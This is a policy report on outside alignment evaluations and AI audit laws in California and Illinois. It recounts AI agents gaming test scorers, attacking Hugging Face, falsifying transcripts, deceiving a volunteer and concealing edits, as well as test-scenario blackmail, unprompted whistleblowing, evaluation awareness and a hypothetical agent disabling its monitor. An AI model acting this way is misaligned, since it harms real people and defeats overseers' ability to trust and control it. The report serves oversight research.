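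SB 53 leaves such laws in force, and it would apply to only some of these complaints. A false statement about managing catastrophic risk could violate it. Testing a dangerous model in a weak enclosure would violate it only if OpenAI's framework had promised a stronger one, because SB 53 sets no containment standard of its own.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

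The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena. The complaint, as CyberScoop quotes it in The Vanguard's report, describes OpenAI's response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Under SB 1047, Bonta could have asked for an auditor's unredacted report on the company. That report might not have fully covered the July incident, because the bill's ban on using unreasonably risky models exempted training and "reasonable evaluation".

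## What outside alignment tests had found by the summer of 2026

By the summer of 2026, no US law required anyone outside an AI company to test what its models were inclined to do. Some outsiders did so anyway, with the companies' permission. They staged scenarios in which a model could misbehave, or reviewed evidence the developer had gathered. After agents attacked real targets that July, outsiders also read the records of the attacks.

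### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's models. Each company accessed the other's models through the public API, with some of the outer safety filters relaxed. Both published their findings on 27 August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that Anthropic tested four OpenAI models alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest test, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 played the user and invented the setting, starting from 250 prompts. They judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models, although o4-mini did worse than o3 on many measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were worse than both at refusing harmful requests. In one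 scenario, a wealth manager asked GPT-4.1 how to invest the savings of a 68-year-old widow who was worried about volatility. The model proposed putting 55 per cent in shares, including leveraged funds and crypto, and calculated how much more the firm would earn in fees.

That model was following a bad instruction, but other scenarios tested what models do without one. In a set of fictional situations where blackmail was possible, o3 used it in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. In another scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists when executives tried to restore preferential treatment for luxury areas. Nobody had told it to, but the auditing model had given it full autonomy and left a file of press contacts where it would look. Because the tester's choices influence such results so much, Bowman and colleagues recommend reading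 the blackmail tests as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how misaligned each model is.

OpenAI (2025) ran 13 scenarios, which it had designed with the nonprofit evaluator Apollo Research, 100 times each. It looked for misaligned actions and for lies about them afterwards. In one scenario, an agent can get a restricted tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. In another, the agent faces an impossible programming task and can falsely report that it has finished. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 schemed least. Anthropic's Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. The two companies' models differed very little overall, even though OpenAI had developed almost all the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models.

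These tests were external but not independent. The two companies sell competing products, each knew the other was testing it, and they exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. A tester in that position could exaggerate a rival's faults, or understate them in the hope of similar treatment. The EU code's definition of independence might not exclude such a tester, because a competitor does not necessarily depend on the developer.

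Limited access also weakened the results. Bowman and colleagues couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and they used software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. The auditing model struggled to stage the complicated scenarios about strategic deception and self-preservation, so the researchers published no scores for them, leaving the least evidence on the behaviours most relevant to loss of control.

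### Training against covert behaviour

Some models wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. OpenAI quotes Opus 4 writing that the supervisor's demand for a promise "might be a test of decision-making under pressure". OpenAI concedes that this makes the results harder to interpret.

The same problem affects a study that Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025. They trained models not to act covertly, meaning not to hide relevant actions or information from the people they work for. In tests afterwards, the models acted covertly much less often, but they also often recognised that they were being tested. Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement.

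The effect could be large. Suppose an agent acts covertly in 20 per cent of runs when it believes the scenario is real, and never when it suspects a test. Before training, it never suspects a test. After training, it suspects a test in 95 per cent of runs. Its overall rate of covert action then falls from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, although it is just as likely as before to act covertly when it believes the scenario is real.

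Reasoning traces show only some of the cases in which a model suspects a test, so they can't fully correct for this. Runs whose traces mention a test may also differ from the rest in other ways, because a clumsy scenario is more likely to make a model suspicious and may also give it less temptation to misbehave.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Outsiders can also look for weaknesses like this by reading everything a developer relies on to call a model safe. METR did this for Anthropic several times. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed drafts of a pilot risk report, with and without redactions, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance.

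METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, is the most detailed of these reviews to deal with alignment. It examines Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk that the model would commit sabotage, which Anthropic defined as autonomous action that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR didn't repeat Anthropic's alignment tests, though it drew on its own measurements of the model's abilities.

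METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was less satisfied with the reasoning behind four general claims Anthropic relied on. In the table, "dangerous goals" is short for Anthropic's term "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which roughly means a model's own consistent set of harmful aims.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
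|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

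The word "uncertain" matters most, because finding no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's results, and it pointed to minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

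In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one experiment, which tested how well the model could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This information, which was not in the public report, made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered faults.

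In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the report's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. The dispute was mainly about capability, but it shows that a reviewer can reject a developer's argument and still agree that the model is safe enough.

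METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time on the risks from their internal use of AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked the companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. METR expected "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without the developer's permission, to become substantially harder to shut down over the following months.

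### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, which roughly means able to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose the directors) can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The redaction condition gives Anthropic a reason to publish more, but it also means that a report with few redactions needs no outside reviewer, however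 capable the model is.

The trust can request a review even when neither condition holds. Anthropic (2026) added this power in April, along with a requirement that the trust approve the choice of reviewers. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the trust had not used this power for the August 2026 risk report and urges it to do so next time.

Anthropic's standards for reviewers are strict and cover alignment. They require expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and propensities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its reviewers and their superiors may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. Given the personal ties it has disclosed, METR would have to choose its reviewers carefully.

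A reviewer gets the report with almost no redactions, has 30 days to comment, and can publish anything except confidential information. But Anthropic sends the report out after its chief executive approves it, so the review may come too late to influence the decision. The clause also gives the reviewer no right to test the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that the risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic separately promises a third-party compliance audit of its procedures about once a year.

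### Unrequested actions in a British cyber test

UK AISI obtained some of the clearest evidence about alignment by accident in July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that agents try to break into. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that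 AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of AISI's runs, but that figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the percentage might be very different if AISI repeated the exercise.

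The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its analysis was giving mixed results.

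AISI set out to measure what the models could do when it removed their restrictions, and it also learned something about the actions they take without being asked. It planned an independent review of the incident with METR.

### The Hugging Face investigation

A larger incident, which is central to California's suit, had happened at OpenAI earlier that month. The company was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software using a specified flaw. Some of them ended up attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and METR published a separate investigation the same day.

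Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

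The agents seem to have attacked in order to cheat on the test. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale.

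OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, a copy of the messages, and answers from staff. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents to its own systems, and its plans to fix the problems. It could remove any non-public information from the published report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected its judgement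 calls while editing.

The investigators estimated they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, and they could not rule out that an agent had successfully altered its own records. They did not investigate whether OpenAI had caused the behaviour by training its agents to work together. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and in one case played down an agent's deception. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

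METR has since argued for investigations into root causes, which would require a very different kind of access from six days on the premises. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changes.

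### Whether a law could cite these tests

Some researchers doubt that results from alignment tests hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure the tests reveal much beyond their specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results vary more for groups of agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face, than for a single model. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

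The events of July 2026 only partly answer this objection. Agents acted against real people and companies, so the behaviour is not confined to fictional offices and supervisors. But both incidents happened during cyber tests in which filters were switched off and some tasks were impossible or seemed to be, and neither shows how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

There is also no agreed pass mark. METR criticised the Opus 4.6 report partly because Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Even a perfect score is hard to interpret. If an agent behaves well in all 100 runs of a scenario, its true rate of misbehaviour in that scenario could still be about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about three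 million to show that it is below one in a million. That difference matters a great deal for an agent like Larkfield's Cedar, which handles millions of tasks a month. More runs do not help if the model behaves well because it has recognised the scenario as a test.

Imperfect tests and reviews still find failures that developers miss. METR pointed to misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 4.6 had not caught, and AISI saw models already trained by their developers deceive real people in ways AISI had not anticipated. The tests can also provide some reassurance. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called evaluation results among the best evidence about the safety of companies' models.

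The sceptics' points count heavily against a law that bans any model scoring above a fixed rate of misbehaviour. Developers could look for testers with easy scenarios, and they would have a reason to train models in ways that happen to make them better at recognising tests. These points are much weaker against a law that requires an outsider to run alignment tests and publish the results with the number of runs, the access, the time allowed and any signs of evaluation awareness. Legislators would not need to agree on a pass mark, and a regulator could still demand an explanation when an agent misbehaves. Companies promised more outside work on alignment in the voluntary agreements of October and November 2026, but a regulator cannot use those promises to require a test that a company would rather skip.

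## The annual audit required by Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires a compliance audit, but it doesn't require the auditor to test what a model can do or is inclined to do.

Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's SB 53, including the training threshold, the definition of catastrophic risk and the revenue threshold of $500 million for a "large frontier developer". Only large developers need an audit. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large retailer would qualify as a large developer if it trained a model above the training threshold.

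The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

### Evaluators and auditors

One of the two clauses on outside reviewers requires the annual audit. The other, which legislators took almost word for word from California, requires a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" each time it releases a new or substantially modified model.

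| | Third-party evaluator | Third-party auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Help assess catastrophic risk, for instance by testing a model | Check whether the company complied with section 10 of the act |
| Must the company use one? | No, but it must disclose how far it did | Yes, every year |
| Duty begins | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Expertise the act requires | None | Demonstrated competence to perform the audit |
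| Independence the act requires | None | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result |
| Access | Whatever the company offers | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| What the public sees | The company's own summary | A summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report |

The act's rules on independence and access apply to the auditor who reads the records, but not to anyone who might test the model.

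### What the auditor checks

The auditor must examine "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. Law firms summarise the audit's scope differently. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes an audit of the framework requirements, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general.

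The wording supports a reading in between. Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency reports, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, the ban on materially false or misleading statements, and the rules on redaction. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in section 20. If a model deceived its developer and the developer told nobody, the auditor wouldn't have to look into the missing report unless the developer had promised one in its framework.

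Some descriptions of the law go further than its text. The headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to third-party audits "of AI models". According to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026), companies must prove their systems safe before the public gets them. But the audit is annual and is not tied to release dates, so a model could be on sale for ten months before the auditor starts reviewing it.

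Section 10 doesn't require a developer to run any particular test either. As in California, a large developer writes its own framework and must comply with it. The auditor compares the developer's conduct with that framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it evaluates neither the model's capability nor the adequacy of its safeguards.

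The access rules suit an audit of documents. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, along with any other materials she reasonably needs. The company can require her to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention access to a model or interviews with staff, though an auditor would almost certainly need to talk to staff to assess a company's internal controls.

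The auditor may still be able to test a model in some cases. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a monitor will catch 99 per cent of attempts to disable it. The auditor could argue that she needs to rerun the test to check that figure, just as a financial auditor can redo a calculation she doubts. The company could reply that "materials" in the act means records, and the act doesn't settle which reading is correct.

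She could also cite the clause on federal law. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime instead of with its own law only if that regime requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", under requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own. Legislators may therefore have expected the state's audit to examine the risk assessments closely, but that is a weak basis for demanding a model test.

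### The report and the penalties

The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10, describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend how to improve compliance. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people with real authority to run them. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor must sign it. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information she reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether she ran any tests.

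Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must justify each kind of redaction as far as it safely can.

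The act lets the attorney general request access to the report, but again "with redactions". California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let that state's attorney general see the full version. The Illinois act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. The company must keep its unredacted copy for as long as a model is in use, plus five years.

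The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

A company that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue. A bad report doesn't in itself lead to a penalty or stop a release, but it lists deviations that the attorney general can pursue. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators".

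### One auditor at two companies

Suppose that in early 2029 the same auditor visits Larkfield, the developer of Cedar, and Westmere, an invented rival that sells a similar agent.

In its framework, Westmere promises to run alignment evaluations before each release. Its staff will give the agent 1,000 varied, ordinary tasks in which it could evade supervision. If the agent does so in more than 1 per cent of runs, the chief safety officer must approve the release in writing and give reasons.

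Westmere released two agents in 2028. In testing, the first evaded supervision in 4 of 1,000 runs. The company brought forward the release of the second, and staff stopped testing it after 300 runs, in which it had evaded supervision 6 times. Although this was a rate of 2 per cent, nobody gave written approval, and the transparency report said that Westmere had tested the agent "in line with our framework".

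The auditor can report two material deviations, the shortened test and the missing approval. She can also report that the public statement looks false and that the safety officer seems to have had too little authority to delay the release. The attorney general could then seek penalties.

In its framework, Larkfield sets a threshold for Cedar's ability to escape supervision and promises to test that ability in-house before each release. The framework also describes the monitoring Larkfield uses when its own staff work with Cedar, but it doesn't mention measuring how often Cedar tries to escape. The records show that staff ran every capability test on time, applied the promised safeguards and obtained the right signatures.

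The auditor reports that Larkfield has substantially complied. Cedar might try to escape more often than either of Westmere's agents, but Larkfield has no figure for her to check. She can't call the lack of an alignment test a deviation, because neither the act nor the framework requires one. Her recommendations under the act concern compliance, so advising Larkfield to start testing alignment would go beyond her task, though she is free to do it.

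She could address Cedar's behaviour more directly through the ban on false statements. If Larkfield had publicly claimed that Cedar shows no tendency to evade control, and she found an engineer's memo describing how Cedar had switched off its monitor, she could report the contradiction. If Larkfield had published nothing on the subject, she would find it much harder to include the memo in her report.

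Larkfield ends up with the cleaner report although it knows less about its agent. A customer who read only the two summaries might choose Cedar. The audit therefore gives companies a reason to promise little or to make their promises vague. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points to existing frameworks with lines such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check, and wants other states to set standards for what a framework must contain. Illinois, like California, has only a mild deterrent, which is that a company must publicly justify dropping a promise.

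### Supporters and opponents

The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day of the House vote, OpenAI released a governance framework that it had designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately respond when NBC News asked for their views, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*.

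Both companies have plausible reasons to support a law that will regulate them. They already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so an audit would probably require less new work from them than from a rival that does neither. They may also prefer similar laws in several states to fifty different ones. Capitol News Illinois reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that industry lobbyists were urging legislators towards a "de facto" national standard.

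The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. NetChoice told a House committee in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". NetChoice also criticized a ban on "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a definition of child safety risk, neither of which is in the law Pritzker signed.

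CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) made the narrower argument that Illinois should first find out, as Virginia had decided to do, whether credible auditors exist and what standards they would apply.

### Who could do the audit

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". They must also have demonstrated competence, including experience "employing or contracting with" people who understand the safety of frontier models. An auditing firm could therefore use outside experts. It needs no licence, and the state keeps no register of approved auditors.

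Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", though it would surely cover shares. The developer may pay the auditor, so a firm that earned all its income from one developer might still qualify, though the EU code would probably treat it as dependent. It is less clear whether free computing credits, like those METR used in its OpenAI investigation, would count as a financial interest. An auditor whose spouse works for the developer would only have to disclose the relationship.

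In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the bill, said companies could use the four big accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). He thought they might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR.

In an opinion piece that The Korea Times reprinted, James and Chase Malackowski write that accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a stated framework but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators, they write, have that expertise, but they test models instead of certifying compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a new profession of AI auditors.

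The act forbids only financial interests, so they are wrong to say that it forbids such research relationships. But an evaluator who needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model has a reason to be lenient. And if she tested one of the company's models during the year, she would be auditing records of her own work.

How much an accounting firm's inexperience matters depends on the framework. At Larkfield, the auditor mostly checks dates and signatures against promises, which accountants do well. At Westmere, someone has to judge whether the 1,000 scenarios were varied. Staff who wanted a good score could write 1,000 near-copies of one easy scenario, and an accountant who only counted the runs would miss the problem. It would probably work best for an accounting firm to contract a specialist for such questions and list the specialist's ties to the audited company in the report.

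The trade groups' complaint about standards is partly right. Section 10 supplies the requirements the audit should assess, contrary to NetChoice's claim that the act leaves this open. But there is no agreement on how many records an auditor should sample, or how far a company can stray from a safety framework and still have "substantially complied". Auditors might disagree, for example, about whether Westmere's shortened test was a serious failure or an isolated lapse.

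Supporters reply that the expertise will come because the law creates demand for it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the law to act as a "catalyst" for auditing skills and methods. The Malackowskis cite two Chicago precedents, the Board of Trade's standard grades for grain and Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in 1894 to test electrical products. But by their account, neither began with a law requiring inspections. Their better parallel is the federal securities legislation of 1933 and 1934. They write that Congress decided "who was qualified to look" in that case, which Illinois hasn't done.

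The shortage of auditors is a good reason to delay the audit requirement, and Illinois delayed it by about 18 months from the signing. That may be too short. An earlier version of California's SB 53, which included an audit requirement, would have given developers until 2030. But a study of the kind the CCIA wanted would give few firms a reason to train auditors, because the firms would have no clients until a law required audits. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which would also give auditors some practice.

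### Since the signing

The act does not authorize the emergency management agency to set standards for auditors. The agency can prescribe forms, charge fees and decide which federal rules count as equivalent. From January 2029 it must also report every year, with any changes it recommends to the act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill with third-party audits, provided for rulemaking by the attorney general. Under the act that passed, the agency could still publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, as NYU Stern's centre proposes.

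In September 2026, Pritzker created an AI Cabinet of experts and state officials to propose further policy through 2027, according to CBS News' *Illinois Governor JB Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*. In November, he called for federal AI testing and monitoring requirements that would leave state laws in place, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports.

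The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. In December 2025 the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that the commission could do this without clearer authority from Congress. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), noted in July that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but thought Illinois's law might be more exposed to a challenge because it requires an audit.

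Press coverage through November 2026 doesn't appear to mention draft rules under the act or a lawsuit challenging it, although either could exist unreported. FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* lists the act among those due to take effect on 1 January.

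## State-recognised verifiers in California and proposals in Congress

Illinois requires an annual audit but keeps no list of who is qualified to do one. On 9 September 2026, two months after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, under which California will recognise and register outside assessors of AI. Neither law requires a company to hire one. In Congress, two representatives want the federal government to license such assessors and want the largest developers to use them.

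### How verification organisations would work

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes the basic scheme, which he opposes:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and doesn't prescribe the tests.

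2. It licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve that outcome.

3. A developer that opts in has one of these organisations certify it, and in return gets some protection from lawsuits.

4. If a verifier fails to ensure the outcome, the government can revoke its licence.

Scholl discusses the version championed by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. He notes that it resembles a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Fathom, however, says in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that its staff developed the model a decade ago.

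The two versions differ on penalties. Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer while keeping it as a client. According to Scholl, Fathom's verifiers could not do this, so a verifier could punish a developer only by dropping it as a client and losing the income.

Fathom's version relies more on rewards. Under the early text of SB 813, a bill that Fathom sponsored, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. The reward for developers would have been legal protection. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Later versions of the bill dropped this presumption, according to the legislature's summaries.

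### What SB 813 requires of the state

Legislators rewrote the bill several times. One version would have created a state commission to write AI safety standards. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the standards, a change welcomed by BSA, a software industry group. Some published summaries of the law still describe the earlier version.

Under SB 813 as signed, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising an independent verification organisation (IVO), decide what applicants must submit, and develop procedures for suspending or removing a verifier that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or lets its cybersecurity lapse. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing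 AI companies.

The law sets no date for recognising the first verifier. Once recognised, a verifier must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that could affect its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after recognition and doesn't have to cover what the verifier found at any company.

To assess independence, the agency must consider whether a verifier has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The wording closely follows the EU code's definition but omits "financial". SB 813 separately allows a verifier to charge market rates, provided that its fee doesn't depend on the result, and requires it to ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement. A firm with a single client would have trouble meeting the EU code's definition, but might qualify in California if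 the agency believed its judgement was sound.

SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

Companies that volunteer for audits get much less legal protection than the early bill offered. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Larkfield could tell a jury that a verifier had audited Cedar, and the jury would decide how much weight to give that. The injured person could presumably point to any criticisms in the audit.

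### The register of auditors

AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. It can concern any kind of AI, so most covered audits may not involve frontier models.

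If a frontier developer such as Larkfield hired an auditor to check whether it had followed its safety framework, as SB 53 requires, the auditor would have to register. A researcher who measured how often Cedar tries to escape supervision probably wouldn't, because she would be studying the agent and not Larkfield's legal controls. The distinction is less clear if Larkfield promises that measurement in its framework, since SB 53 would then require the company to do it.

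Registered auditors must follow rules on independence that go well beyond the Illinois ban on financial interests:

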